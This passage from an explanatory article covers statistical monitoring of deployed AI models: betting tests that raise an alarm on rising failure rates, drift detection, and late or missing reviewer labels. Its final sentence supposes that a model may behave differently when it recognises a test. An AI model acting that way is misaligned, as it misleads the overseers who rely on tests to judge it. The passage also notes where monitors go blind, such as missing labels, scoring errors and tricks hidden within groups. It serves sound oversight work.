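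A better solution is to divide the initial wealth into twelve equal stakes and start betting one of them each month. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 20, which keeps the false-alarm probability for the whole year at 5%. A new stake has to grow 240-fold to reach 20 alone, which takes about 1,100 audits, or 11 days, if the drift begins at the start of the month. If the drift begins later in the month, the current stake has already shrunk, and the alarm may not sound until the next stake has grown.

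### Drift detection without labels

A company can also look for changes in the requests, which needs no reviewers and is far quicker in the example. When a fifth of requests are obfuscated instead of one in a hundred, a similar betting test on the share of requests in each group typically needs only about ten logged requests to detect the change, provided that the company can reliably sort requests into groups.

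A change in the requests can also lower the failure rate. If obfuscated requests disappeared, the failure rate would fall from 0.28% to 0.18%, but about 300 logged requests without an obfuscated one would still be enough to reject the hypothesis that the mix was unchanged. For this reason, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. It covers models for diagnosis and risk prediction, and cites a review that found plans for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US drug regulator.

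Tests on inputs alone also miss any change in the chance of failure on the same input. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume there is no such change, and that users usually can't check that assumption without labels. The tests also lose power when inputs have many dimensions, as text does. Grouping requests makes a change in their mix easier to detect but hides a new trick within a group.

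Dolin and colleagues propose that the company test for a loss of performance once it has found a change in the data. For a language model, running the random audits all the time is safer, because the most worrying changes may not be visible in the requests.

### Late and missing labels

Reviewers take time, and Dolin and colleagues note that in medicine the true outcome may arrive late or never. A two-week delay postpones the alarm by two weeks but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the tester fixes each bet before seeing the result. The tester should also enter results in the order of the draws. If reviewers confirm obvious failures within a day but take a week over ordinary replies, entering results as they arrive would make the early results greatly overstate the failure rate in the traffic and could cause a false alarm.

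Missing labels are a more serious problem, because the interactions that reviewers cannot judge may fail more often than the rest. The tester can count them as passes and keep the alarm's 5% guarantee, but has to count them as failures to keep an upper bound on the failure rate valid. If 3% of audits have no label, the upper bound can never fall to 1%, and the alarm may miss a real rise in failures. The share of missing labels therefore has to be well below the failure-rate limit the company wants to enforce.

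Scoring errors can also prevent an alarm. If reviewers miss half of all failures, they will record a failure rate of 1.08% after the drift instead of 2.15%. The recorded rate is still above the limit, but a tester who bets λ = 1 will lose wealth on average.

### When to test again

The company needs to run new tests if it changes the model version or the scoring rule. If it wrote a new rule without looking at the stored outputs, it may be able to rescore them instead.

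A change in traffic requires less work, because the company can recombine its existing group bounds using the new mix of requests in its logs. It has to act only if the total exceeds the limit. In the drift example the combined bound was 3.7%, which is above the limit, so the company would have known of the problem from its logs before the audits raised an alarm. It could then hold back obfuscated requests while developers work on a repair, and test the repaired version on new inputs.

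If the alarm sounds while the mix of requests is unchanged, the failure rate within at least one group has probably risen. The company should compare each group's audits with the release report. A rise in one group may come from a new kind of request, which the next round of tests should include. A rise in all groups suggests an unrecorded change to the service or to the scoring. If live requests have failed more often than expected from the tests ever since release, the model may have behaved differently when it recognised a test, in which case repeating the same tests would not help.
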